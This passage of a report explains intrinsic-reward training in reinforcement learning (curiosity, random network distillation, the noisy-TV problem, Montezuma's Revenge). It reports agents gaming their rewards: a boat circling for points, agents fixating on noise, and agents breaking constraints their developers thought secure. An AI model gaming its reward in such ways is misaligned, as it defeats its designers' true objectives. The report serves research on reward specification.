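# Training reinforcement-learning agents on intrinsic reward alone: how the reward is specified and where the risks lie

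## What it means to train without the environment's reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a number called the reward. The reward normally comes from the task, such as points in a video game, a win at chess, or code that passes its tests. Some researchers withhold that reward throughout training, a practice called intrinsic-only training. Their programs learn instead from a number they compute themselves, such as how surprising the last observation was, or from a number that another trained model supplies. Because the reward is a designer's main way of giving such a program a purpose, training without the task's reward raises a safety question about what the program will end up pursuing.

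### Agent, policy, episode, return

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is everything it acts on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes their exchange as a loop. The agent takes an action, and the environment sends back an observation, such as the screen of a game or the readings from a robot's joints. The agent then updates its internal record of the situation and picks the next action. The policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the situation. In modern systems it is a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it. An episode is one run from a starting point to an end point, such as a single game, though some tasks have no natural end.

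Each step also brings a reward, r. The agent does not learn to maximise the next reward but the return, a sum of all the rewards still to come in which later ones count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99 and the only reward is a 1 at the goal. An agent that reaches the goal in 15 steps has a return of 0.86, slightly higher than the 0.84 for an agent that takes 17 steps. If γ were 0, only the immediate reward would matter.

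The learning algorithm changes the policy to increase this sum. The designer's intentions affect the procedure only through the numbers r.

### Why anyone would leave the reward out

Reward values are hard to get right. For many tasks the simplest accurate reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else, but an agent that starts by acting at random may never receive a 1. Designers therefore write denser rewards that also count partial progress, mostly by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), surveyed 24 experts, of whom 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward. In research on self-driving cars, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight publications whose authors described their process had tuned the reward by hand until the car drove acceptably.

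Hand-written rewards are often wrong even when the task is tiny. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to write a reward for an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the aim is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible with its hunger satisfied. Of the experts, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended. The researchers attribute many of these errors to people's tendency to score each situation by how good it looks. The algorithm adds up the scores over the whole run, so a long series of middling scores can outweigh the behaviour the expert wanted.

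Language models can now write and revise reward code, usually with better results than people get. That saves labour, but the final score may still not measure the right thing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a small human study in which nine of 67 trained policies for a simulated humanoid earned more than 75% of the reward that came with the benchmark. The raters, two of the paper's authors, judged the movement of all nine unnatural.

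OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the standard example of a wrong reward, an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, although most people would take its aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it circled repeatedly, knocking over three targets and timing its laps to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

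The true objective, what the designers wanted done, was to finish the race. The score was the proxy reward, the quantity the agent trains on. It stands in for the true objective because a computer can measure it. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways that fail or harm the true objective. Formal definitions are based on whether optimising the proxy can lower the true reward. Reward hacking doesn't require cunning. The boat was trained only to raise its score, and it could do that in the lagoon.

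*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that an agent should treat a written reward only as evidence of what the designer wants, because the designer wrote it with certain training situations in mind. OpenAI proposed similar remedies: let the agent imitate human players, let people rate its episodes, or infer the usual goal of a racing game from many similar games. Each of these gives the agent more information about what people want, whereas dropping the environment reward removes information and does not solve the boat's problem. A boat that never learned from the score would not circle for points, but nothing in its training would particularly encourage it to finish the race either.

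In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) argue for dropping the environment's reward because nobody can write a dense reward by hand for every environment. They also point to babies, who seem to explore without a goal and learn skills that turn out to be useful later. A single period of exploration might then serve many tasks the designer has not yet thought of.

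### Three set-ups

Write e for the environment reward at a given step and i for an intrinsic reward, one that the agent computes from its own experience or that a learned model computes. There are three ways to train:

- on the environment reward only, r = e;
- on the environment reward plus an intrinsic bonus, r = e + βi, where the number β sets the weight of the bonus;
- on the intrinsic reward alone, r = i, with e used at most to evaluate the agent.

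*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a weighted sum as a usual way to combine the environment's reward, e, with an intrinsic bonus. A typical bonus is large for actions the agent has seldom tried in a given situation and shrinks as it tries them more. This keeps the agent exploring in tasks where e is almost always zero. If the bonus has a weight β of 0.1, ten units of surprise count as much as one point of score. If the agent pursues surprise at the expense of score, the lost points lower its return. In intrinsic-only training, lost points don't affect the return, which is the main reason to treat it as a separate case and not as training with a larger bonus.

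*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) shows how strict the separation can be. Its agents explore under one of 24 intrinsic rewards while learning a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from each action. A second policy learns the task from the task reward, but the researchers block its training signal from reaching either the exploration policy or the world model. In a later phase, they let the task reward update the world model too, so that phase no longer counts as intrinsic-only.

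Even when the policy is trained without the game score, researchers can still see it. They can compare several intrinsic formulas by the game scores that result and keep the best. In the related field of automated reward writing, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* calls a search for a reward supervised if it uses the benchmark score as feedback and unsupervised if it has no access to it. An agent can therefore train without any environment reward even though a supervised search chose its intrinsic reward.

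### Where the specification goes

Specifying a reward means choosing the reward and everything else that determines what the agent pursues. Training on intrinsic reward alone moves this choice to places where it is harder to notice.

Without the environment's reward, much of the designer's judgment about what matters goes into the intrinsic reward formula. A curiosity reward, for example, is essentially the error of a model that predicts the next observation, and the designer has to decide what the model should predict. It could be every pixel on the screen, a compressed summary of the screen, or a summary learned by a network trained to infer which action led from one image to the next. Burda and colleagues tried all of these. The last kind favours whatever the agent can affect and may leave out things it cannot affect immediately, so choosing a summary involves judging what deserves the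 agent's attention.

Even without the environment's reward, the training set-up can reveal the task. Most games signal when an episode ends, and that signal can carry information about the goal. Burda and colleagues note that a reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 at death, with no reference to points, is enough for a high score in some Atari games, such as Breakout, because survival and scoring go together in those games. They therefore removed the end-of-episode signal. They could not remove the influence of level design. Designers lay out levels so that a player who makes progress keeps meeting new things, and Burda and colleagues suggest that this may be why curiosity so often leads to points.

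Published work often leaves out details that help determine which behaviour is best. Of the ten driving papers that *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* focuses on, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. A gap in the set-up can matter as much as a gap in the reward formula. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, includes both agents that game their training signal and agents that break constraints their developers had thought secure.

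### Sources of intrinsic reward

The word "intrinsic" has no settled definition. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines an intrinsic reward as one that depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime and uses no hidden properties of the environment. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) focuses more on why the agent acts than on where the signal arises, so an animal that looks for food because it is hungry is extrinsically motivated, even though hunger arises inside it. By that test, a network that has learned people's preferences is a doubtful case, even if it runs inside the agent. This report includes such networks because training on their output alone also leaves out the environment's reward, but it sorts rewards by source to keep the difference clear.

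| Source of the reward | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|
| Prediction and novelty | Observations that a model predicts badly, or that differ from earlier ones |
| Control over outcomes | Situations where the agent's actions strongly determine what it observes next |
| A reward model trained on outside judgements | Behaviour that resembles what people, or a score, rated highly before |
| A pretrained model's opinion | Events that a language or vision model rates as good, or as matching a description |
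| The learner's own confidence | Answers about which the learner itself is most certain |

The categories overlap. Keller and colleagues, who divide the prediction and novelty group in two, point out that some algorithms combine several mechanisms.

Sources of intrinsic reward differ greatly in how much they reflect the designer's goals. Rewards based on prediction error or control specify no task. A reward model trained on human comparisons encodes little besides the human preferences inferred from those comparisons. Pretrained models fall in between. Murphy gives the example of MineCLIP, a network trained on videos paired with text. A person writes a goal, such as shearing a sheep, and the network scores how well the last few frames of the game Minecraft match it.

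### Four questions for every case

Intrinsic-only experiments range from arcade games to language models, and the same four questions make them comparable:

1. What exactly earns reward?
2. Where do the designer's wishes enter?
3. How does the behaviour depart from the true objective?
4. How does anyone check?

In the boat example, the agent earned reward by hitting targets. The designers wanted it to race, so they picked a racing game and assumed that its score would reflect the race. The agent never completed the course, but its score was excellent, so someone had to watch where the boat was going to notice the problem.

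An agent trained on intrinsic reward can collect plenty of it without exploring any further. Belikov describes agents rewarded for prediction error that get stuck watching a source of noise, and agents rewarded for control that get stuck flipping a switch with many settings. Belikov thinks changes to the agent probably cannot solve this, and proposes limits in the environment, such as an energy supply that runs down. If that is right, part of the specification would always have to be outside the reward.

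Training on intrinsic reward alone makes an agent's performance easier to check, because the game score was never part of training and can serve as a separate metric. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to log real task metrics separately from the training reward, since a hacked reward looks like success. But the score is still a proxy, as the boat showed, and Burda and colleagues caution that game rewards can be arbitrary and need not track how well a curious agent explores. Human ratings do not resolve this problem either. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people's ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for a set of robot-arm tasks but only 0.26 for the humanoid. The paper attributes the weak agreement partly to the use of video, in which viewers can hardly judge quantities such as the forward speed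 of a robot with a poor gait.

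## Curiosity alone in 54 environments

Burda and colleagues wanted to know how much an agent could learn from a single intrinsic reward, curiosity. Their 54 environments were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two physics simulations (a four-legged robot called Ant and a paddle that juggles balls) and two 3D mazes. In the main experiments, the agents trained without any environment reward, except in the mazes.

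Burda and colleagues took the reward from a smaller project by some of the same people. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) tested it on Super Mario Bros. and on a maze built from the shooting game Doom. With no points for anything, the Mario agent crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies on the way. It couldn't get past a pit that takes an exact sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to clear. Burda and colleagues trained the Mario agent about 100 times longer and added many more games.

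### The reward

At each step the agent sees an observation x_t and takes an action a_t, after which it sees x_{t+1}. Its curiosity reward is

r_t = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

Here φ is a function that turns a screen into a list of numbers, called features, and f is a neural network that predicts the features of the next screen. The reward is the squared distance between the predicted and actual features. If φ produced only two numbers, and f predicted (3, 1) when the actual features were (3, 4), the reward would be 9.

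The formula is a special case of surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. If the model predicts a normal distribution with a fixed variance, surprisal equals squared error, apart from constants.

The network f trains on the agent's own experience, so its errors, and with them the reward, shrink wherever the agent has spent time. To keep getting reward, the agent has to go where f still predicts badly. This also makes training harder, because the reward for the same action in the same place falls as f improves. Burda and colleagues put a good deal of effort into stabilizing training, for example by rescaling the rewards as it went on.

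### Choosing what to predict

What counts as surprising under the formula depends on the choice of φ. The agent can never earn reward for anything φ leaves out, however unusual it is.

Pathak and colleagues illustrate the problem with leaves moving in a breeze. A model that predicts pixels will never predict the leaves accurately, so an agent rewarded for pixel errors can keep watching them indefinitely. Pathak and colleagues divide the things that change the agent's view into three groups: those the agent controls, those it can't control but that affect it (such as a car with another driver), and those it can't control and that don't affect it, such as the leaves. They argue that good features should represent the first two groups and exclude the third.

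They tried to get such features, called inverse-dynamics features, by training a network to predict which action the agent took between two consecutive screens. The leaves don't help with that prediction, so training doesn't push the network to represent them. To test this, Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of the agent's view in the Doom maze with white noise. The agent, which also had a reward for reaching the goal, still achieved a perfect score. A version that predicted pixels had solved the same maze without the noise, but struggled when the noise was added.

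Burda and colleagues compared four choices of φ using three criteria. Features should be compact (low-dimensional and free of irrelevant detail), sufficient (retaining everything important), and stable, because features that change during training also change the reward.

| Features φ | How they arise | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The raw screen | No | Yes | Yes |
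| Random | A network with random weights that never trains | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Autoencoder | A network that learns to compress screens and rebuild them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse dynamics | A network that learns to guess the action between two screens | Yes | Maybe | No |

No choice of φ meets all three criteria. An autoencoder keeps noise along with everything else, while inverse-dynamics features may leave out a distant threat. Choosing φ is therefore part of specifying the reward, even though φ is defined without reference to a goal.

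Pixels did badly everywhere, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. Random features did surprisingly well. The autoencoder also did well but was somewhat unstable, so most of the later experiments used random or inverse-dynamics features. The designers compared the features by game score on eight Atari games and Mario. They didn't train any agent on the score, but it influenced their view of which features worked.

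The ranking also depends on whether the agent must handle new levels. Inverse-dynamics features beat random ones in only 55% of the Atari games. The gap was clearer on Mario, where Burda and colleagues trained agents on Level 1-1 and then on other levels, still with curiosity as the only reward. Both kinds of features carried over to Level 1-2, which looks similar, but only the inverse-dynamics features carried over to Level 1-3, which has a different colour scheme.

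### Removing the game-over signal

Most reinforcement-learning code signals the end of an episode to the agent and stops adding up rewards at that point. The curiosity reward is a squared prediction error, which is never negative, so a longer game nearly always gives a larger total. The end-of-episode cutoff alone would therefore teach the agent to survive.

If the agent earns an average of 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, an endless future is worth about 100. If the sum stops at death, the agent loses all 100 by dying, even when there is nothing left to explore. This is why a reward of 1 per step alive, mentioned in the previous section, is enough for an agent to learn to play Breakout well. A reward that was always negative would teach the agent to end the game as fast as possible.

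Burda and colleagues therefore keep summing rewards after the agent dies and the next game begins. Dying becomes an ordinary transition from the current screen to the opening screen. In the example, an agent that dies now loses the difference between what it could expect to earn from where it was and what it can expect to earn from the start, rather than 100.

The agents learned to avoid dying anyway. Every game begins in the same place, so f is trained most on the opening and predicts it best, and returning to it gives the agent very little reward. In Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, and each hit leaves a more complicated pattern. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which f already predicts well. Pathak and colleagues had offered much the same explanation for why their Mario agent learned to dodge enemies.

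A curiosity reward does not reliably teach agents to survive. These agents avoided dying because it returned them to a familiar part of the game, where the reward was low. In a game that restarted in a different, unfamiliar place each time, the same reward could favour dying.

### What the agents did

On Atari, agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. The caption to the full results gives slightly lower figures, about 71% and 67%, for most of the training period. A randomly acting agent is easy to beat in most Atari games, but in some games, including Breakout, the scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself.

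The agent did better in Mario when Burda and colleagues ran 2,048 copies of the game in parallel instead of 128. It discovered 11 different levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In the physics simulations, the agent learned to intercept and strike balls with a paddle, and the Ant agent developed something like a walk. Ant's environment reward measures progress along a track, but the agent was free to wander in any direction, so the reward was a poor measure of how well it explored.

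Pong is the clearest example of curiosity rewarding something other than winning. Against the built-in computer opponent, the agent's games grew longer while its score levelled off. It was maximising the number of times the ball bounced, because the ball's movement is hard to predict during a rally and a point ends the rally.

Burda and colleagues then had curiosity-trained agents control both paddles in Pong. Because the score means nothing in that set-up, they tracked how long the games lasted. The rallies eventually became so long that they hit a limit of the Atari emulator, which began cycling through random background colours and stopped responding to the agents' actions. The long rallies show impressive skill but fail as a way of playing Pong, because the point of the game is to make the other side miss.

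In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the agents did worse than random, and a caption in the paper says that in some environments the agent seems to minimise the score. The paper gives two possible reasons. The score may have little to do with exploration in those games, or the agent may have explored inefficiently. Scores alone can't show which reason applies, because an agent that explores well but ignores the points can score as low as one that gets stuck. Game length helped to answer this question for Pong, and the authors also published videos of play in all 54 environments.

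### Is it the games?

Burda and colleagues suggest that an agent can collect points without ever seeing the score because the game's levels are designed to reward progress with new sights. If so, the result would not carry over to environments that were not designed this way.

The suggestion is plausible, but the paper offers it as an explanation after the fact. A direct test would alter a game so that new sights appeared away from where the agent scores points. The paper doesn't include such a test, and the existing evidence is less direct.

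In Mario, Pathak and colleagues trained one agent on Level 1 and then on Level 2, and another on Level 2 only, for slightly longer in total. If the levels form a good curriculum, the first agent should do better. It covered an average distance of 466, against 456 for the second, a difference well within the error bars. But 43% of the first agent's attempts got beyond a distance of 600, compared with 28% of the second's, which mildly supports the idea that the levels form a good curriculum.

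There is also evidence from tasks other than score-driven video games. Li (2026), in *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards*, used agents trained on prediction error as a baseline for a different method. In one task, Taxi, a cab on a small grid has to fetch and deliver a passenger, and loses points for wasted moves and illegal pick-ups. The prediction-error agents scored −1,263, far worse than the −772 of agents whose reward was always zero. This fits the game-design explanation, since nothing about Taxi makes deliveries more surprising than mistakes.

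In the other task, CartPole, the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart. Here prediction error did better than zero reward, scoring 81 against 9. However, the CartPole score is the number of steps before the pole falls, and Li's environments still reported when an episode had ended. Some of the gain may therefore come from the leak that Burda and colleagues had closed. The comparison is also weak, because an agent that always pushes the cart in the same direction scores about 9.

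Curiosity can also fail to produce the intended behavior in environments that people made for play-like tasks. Google's 2018 blog post *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents in DMLab, a set of 3D tasks in which the player carries a laser-like gadget. When the task was to find a valuable item in a maze, the agent with Pathak's curiosity reward spent its time tagging walls with the gadget, because the marks were a steady source of prediction errors and took less effort than finding new parts of the maze.

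Resets probably also explain part of the pattern. Dying returns the agent to the familiar opening, so an agent that avoids the opening stays alive, and in many games staying alive earns points however well the levels are designed. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one about good design, that a curious agent scores points where scoring, or at least surviving, happens to be the easiest way to reach something new.

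Curiosity can still be useful outside games. Keller and colleagues found that it also gathered good training data in physics-control tasks, but a separate policy learned each task from the task's reward.

### The noisy TV

The wall-tagging agent at least had to do something to get its surprises. Pure randomness is worse, because it never stops paying.

Take a screen that shows the result of a fair coin flip, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and give the agent a button that flips the coin. If the model predicts a number p, its expected squared error is

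½(1 − p)² + ½p²

This is smallest at p = ½, where it equals ¼. Training cannot lower it further, so every flip continues to give a reward of ¼. With a discount factor of 0.99, flipping the coin for ever has a return of 0.25 × 100 = 25.

Suppose the agent could instead explore a new room, where the model's error is 1 on the first visit and halves on each later one. Even without discounting, the rewards 1 + ½ + ¼ + … total at most 2. An agent that maximises its return will therefore flip the coin, although it has nothing more to learn from it. A screen of 200 such pixels would give a reward of 50 per step.

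Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows static or random channels. Burda and colleagues explain that even with a perfect model, the expected surprisal of a random transition equals its entropy, a measure of randomness, so the agent seeks out the most random transitions. Prediction errors also persist, and are rewarded just the same, in environments that aren't truly random if the model is too simple or the agent can't see enough of what is going on.

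Burda and colleagues did not see this happen in the games, so they built a maze where it should. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one furthest from the goal, which gave a reward of 1. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random.

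The TV drastically slowed learning, but in long enough runs some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) gives a starker account, citing the experiment as a case of an agent drawn to the TV "instead of looking for a goal". Because the agents in the maze had a goal reward to draw them away from the TV, the experiment probably understates the problem for agents trained on curiosity alone.

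The slowdown also affected agents with inverse-dynamics features, even though such features had coped well with white noise in the Doom maze. The difference is probably that the agent controlled the TV with a remote. No action affected the white noise, so it was useless for inferring which action the agent had taken. A sudden change of channel is strong evidence that the agent has just pressed the button, so the features have to represent the TV. Filtering out what the agent can't influence therefore doesn't protect against randomness that the agent itself triggers.

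### Paying for progress

An obvious way to stop rewarding the agent for watching the coin when the model learns nothing from it is to make the reward the drop in the model's error. Once the model has settled on p = ½, its error on the coin stays at ¼, so the reward is zero on average. In the new room, the agent gets reward for as long as the model's predictions are improving.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published the ideas of rewarding error and rewarding improvement in 1991. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes the change from rewarding error to rewarding improvement as a shift from what surprises the agent to what it is coming to understand. But improvement is harder to measure than error. Pathak and colleagues (2017) knew of the proposal but did not use it because they knew of no computationally feasible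 way to measure improvement.

The simplest measure compares the model's error on a transition just before and just after it trains on that transition. This can reward the agent for changes that don't improve the model's later predictions. Suppose the model gives heads a probability of 0.5, the coin lands heads, and one training step moves the prediction to 0.51. The squared error on that flip drops from 0.25 to about 0.24, so the agent gets a reward of about 0.01. The model is no better at predicting the next flip, and the same thing can happen on every flip after that.

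Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, derive a better measure. They start from an ideal reward: the improvement that each training step brings across everything the agent has seen so far. Computing that directly would mean re-testing the model on its whole history at every step. But if one adds up these improvements over the whole of training, without discounting, almost everything cancels. Each transition contributes only its error when the agent met it minus the error that remains at the end of training:

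reward = error now − error that will remain

Setting the second term to zero gives ordinary curiosity, and setting it to the error after a single training step gives the flawed measure above. Bhaskara and Wang train a second network, the critic, to estimate this term. For the coin, the remaining error is ¼, so the reward falls to zero once the model has settled on p = ½. For a learnable transition, the remaining error is close to zero, so the agent receives nearly the full error as reward. If the critic's estimate is too low for some source of noise, the agent keeps returning to that source, which gives the critic the data to correct the estimate.

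Their test was a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each showing 200 black or white pixels. In one half the pattern in each cell was fixed, and in the other half every pixel was a fresh coin flip on each visit. After 35,000 steps they measured the model's error on the learnable half:

| What the agent trained on | Final error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Improvement after one training step | 2.94 |
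| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

The agent that trained on plain prediction error entered the noisy half within a few thousand steps and stayed there. Rewarding one-step improvement worked much better but still did worse than moving at random, which Bhaskara and Wang attribute to the unreliability of an estimate based on one sample. With the critic, the agent spent 71% of the last 5,000 steps in the learnable half. This demonstrates the principle clearly, but every pixel in the noisy half is random, which makes the noise about as easy to detect as possible.

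Hou, An and Du (2025) tested a related reward in richer settings in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. A second network learns the average size of the errors made by the model's previous version, and the reward is that average minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. In a 3D maze where the agents had no other reward, the researchers added either a wall of flickering pixels or an idle action that replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Their agent visited the most places under both kinds of noise, though another method did slightly better without noise.

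Robustness to noise had a larger downside in MountainCar, a task where the agent drives a car out of a valley. Hou and colleagues added an action that freezes the car and shows random readings. Curiosity with inverse-dynamics features covered 91% of the possible positions and speeds without this action and 13% with it. Their own method covered 77% without it and 67% with it, so it explored less than curiosity when there was no noise. They also report good results on Atari, but there they added the bonus to the game score, so those runs don't show what the bonus would do alone.

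Rewarding progress doesn't help an agent that has nothing left to learn within reach. Pathak and colleagues saw the same problem with plain curiosity on Mario's third level. The agent trained on Level 1 covered a distance of 319 there without further training. After it continued to train on Level 3 with curiosity as its reward, it covered only 98. It had reached a passage it couldn't get past and already predicted everything before that point well, so the reward dropped to almost nothing and the policy gradually deteriorated. The researchers compare this to boredom. A reward for progress would have disappeared in the same spot, since a model with nothing new to observe can't improve.

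Belikov doubts that any change on the agent's side can stop agents from getting stuck, whichever information-based reward they use. For coin flips and static, that looks too pessimistic, because a good estimate of the noise level does remove the reward. The doubt is harder to answer when the distraction can be learned. In a maze with endless, slightly different wallpaper, a model could keep improving for a very long time, and an agent rewarded for improvement would have no reason to stop looking at the walls.

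## Montezuma's Revenge played without the score

For years the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge was a standard test of exploration, because an agent can play it for a very long time without scoring a point. The player guides an explorer through a pyramid of rooms full of traps. According to *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), the game has three levels of 24 rooms each. To leave the first room, the explorer has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that an agent acting at random finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and escapes the room once every few million.

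The 2016 paper gave its agent a bonus for rarely seen situations on top of the game score. After 50 million frames, that agent had seen 15 rooms, while an agent without the bonus had seen two. Burda worked with two co-authors from the 54-environment study of curiosity on a new intrinsic reward for novelty, random network distillation (RND). They tested it on Montezuma's Revenge with and without the score.

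### A prediction problem with a fixed answer

RND uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights and never trains. It turns any screen x into a list of numbers, g(x). The predictor network, h, trains on the screens the agent meets and tries to output the same numbers. The agent's reward for reaching a screen is the squared distance between the two lists:

reward = ‖h(x) − g(x)‖²

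The target's numbers are arbitrary, but the error in predicting them is useful. A trained network makes smaller errors on inputs like those it trained on, so a large error suggests that the screen is unfamiliar.

The 54-environment study also used the features of an untrained network, but its model had to forecast the next screen from the current screen and the action. The RND predictor receives the screen whose features it has to match, so it doesn't have to forecast the next one.

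Burda and colleagues checked the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, keeping the total number of images constant. The more examples of the other digit the mixture contained, the smaller the error on new images of that digit. The test also answered the objection that a perfect training procedure could copy the target network exactly, so that even new screens would earn no reward. Ordinary training did not generalise that well.

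The designers still decide what counts as new. The two networks receive a single greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, while the policy receives the last four. A familiar-looking screen therefore produces little reward, even if the agent reached it by a new route. The reward also doesn't distinguish good events from bad ones. In one episode that Burda and colleagues plotted, it spiked when the agent picked up objects, narrowly escaped enemies or lost a life.

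### Four reasons a prediction fails

Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error, of which only the first is a sign of novelty.

| Source of error | Example | Does RND remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little training data | A room the agent has just entered for the first time | No, this is the signal it uses |
| Randomness in the answer | The result of a coin flip | Yes |
| An inadequate model | A network that is too simple or lacks necessary information | Yes |
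| Failed optimisation | Training that misses the best predictor the network could represent | No |

Random network distillation (RND) avoids two of the four sources of prediction error. Its target network always gives the same output for the same screen, so there is no randomness in what the predictor has to learn, and the designers can choose a target that the predictor is able to represent. A curiosity reward based on forecasting can suffer from all four sources, and randomness is the one that produces the noisy-TV problem.

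Because the prediction target is no longer random, a coin flip shown on screen stops earning reward once the predictor has learned the two possible screens, heads and tails. If each flip instead shows 200 random pixels, almost every screen is new to the predictor, so prediction error persists. That error comes from the unfamiliar screens rather than from randomness in the target.

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) tested random network distillation (RND) in a small maze with no environment reward. RND explored the whole maze when moving blocks were the only source of randomness. It did worse when a layer of random pixels sometimes covered the view, and much worse when the agent could trigger that layer by doing nothing. RND therefore handles a few random outcomes better than a reward based on forecasting errors does, but it doesn't solve the noisy-TV problem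 in general.

### Playing on after "game over"

For their runs without the score, Burda and colleagues compared two ways of adding up the novelty reward. An episodic return stops at "game over", while a continuing return also counts the reward from later games. The 54-environment study used a continuing return to avoid giving the agent information about the task through the end-of-episode signal. In Montezuma's Revenge, the choice also affects how much risk the agent takes.

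Burda and colleagues give the example of a player who tries a difficult manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room, although the attempt will probably end the game.

The type of return can reverse such a decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent's future is worth 10 if it stays in rooms it knows. A jump has a one-in-five chance of reaching a new room worth 30, and otherwise ends the game. With an episodic return, the jump is worth 0.2 × 30 = 6, so the agent stays where it is. With a continuing return, a failed jump takes the agent back to the start, where its future might be worth 8. The jump is then worth 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 12.4, so the agent takes it.

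The agents with continuing returns found the most rooms during training and had the highest average game score. In the best setting, with a discount factor of 0.999, one run found 21 rooms, and four of the five runs reached a best return of 6,700 points. The average human score is 4,753. The 2016 agent, which trained on the score as well as a bonus, had a best return of 6,600.

Continuing returns help, but they don't seem to be essential. *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) trained agents with a newer curiosity reward, whose features come from a slowly updated copy of the network that makes the predictions. With episodic returns and no score, these agents found more than 20 rooms on average, compared with 17 for the best published RND result. Guo and colleagues also matched the published RND result with episodic returns when they gave the policy a memory.

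A continuing return suits a game that can always be restarted, because it treats failure as nothing worse than starting again. That makes it a poor fit for any setting where failure does lasting damage. It also explains why Burda and colleagues did not use a continuing return for the game score when they trained agents on both rewards. An agent could have collected some points near the start, got itself killed on purpose and repeated this forever.

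### Why the scores did not last

The scores of agents trained on intrinsic reward alone rose at first, because reaching new rooms requires keys and picking up a key earns points. But their scores did not stay consistently high. Burda and colleagues explain that the agent had no incentive to continue an interaction once it became repetitive.

This fading is easy to calculate for older novelty rewards, which count visits. One formula gives a reward of 1/√n for the nth visit to a situation, so the first visit earns 1, the hundredth 0.1 and the ten-thousandth 0.01. RND has no explicit counter, but its reward shrinks in much the same way because its predictor improves with practice. The game, by contrast, gives as many points for a key in the ten-thousandth game as in the first.

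This is a serious limitation for any job an agent must repeat. A novelty reward may lead a robot to discover how to load a dishwasher, but it gives the robot almost no incentive to do so every evening. The robot may also lose the skill, because training keeps shifting the policy towards whatever is still new. Burda and colleagues saw a smaller gap between episodic and continuing returns when they added the score, and thought this was probably because the score preserved useful behaviour.

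One remedy is to save a copy of the policy while it performs well and train that copy no further. Choosing which copy to keep requires a measure of task performance, and using the game score for this would reintroduce it as a selection rule.

Another remedy is to explore first and learn the task later from the collected data. *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework* (2020) tried this on Montezuma's Revenge. In one test, where the task was to cross a particular room, some agents made a detour to fetch an extra key instead of taking the shortest path. This failure occurred in all five runs that used RND's data and in two of the five that used the paper's own exploration method. That method had visited only slightly more rooms than RND but scored higher, so the number of rooms visited doesn't fully describe what an agent has learned to do.

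The designers also influence how fast the reward fades. When Burda and colleagues ran 128 copies of the game in parallel, they trained the predictor on only a quarter of the experience. Otherwise the predictor would have learned faster, leaving the policy less time to find each new source of reward and use it to reach the next. Fading is a bigger problem in small environments. In the maze used by Jarrett and colleagues, with no added noise, RND reached every part and then stopped exploring because its reward had vanished.

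### A loop at the doorway

Two of the best-known behaviours in the RND paper come from agents that received the game score as well as an intrinsic reward, so they are weaker evidence about intrinsic-only training than the runs described so far. The same causes may still affect agents trained on intrinsic reward alone.

A comparison agent matched the RND agent except that it used the earlier study's curiosity reward with random features. By the end of training, it was moving back and forth between two rooms.

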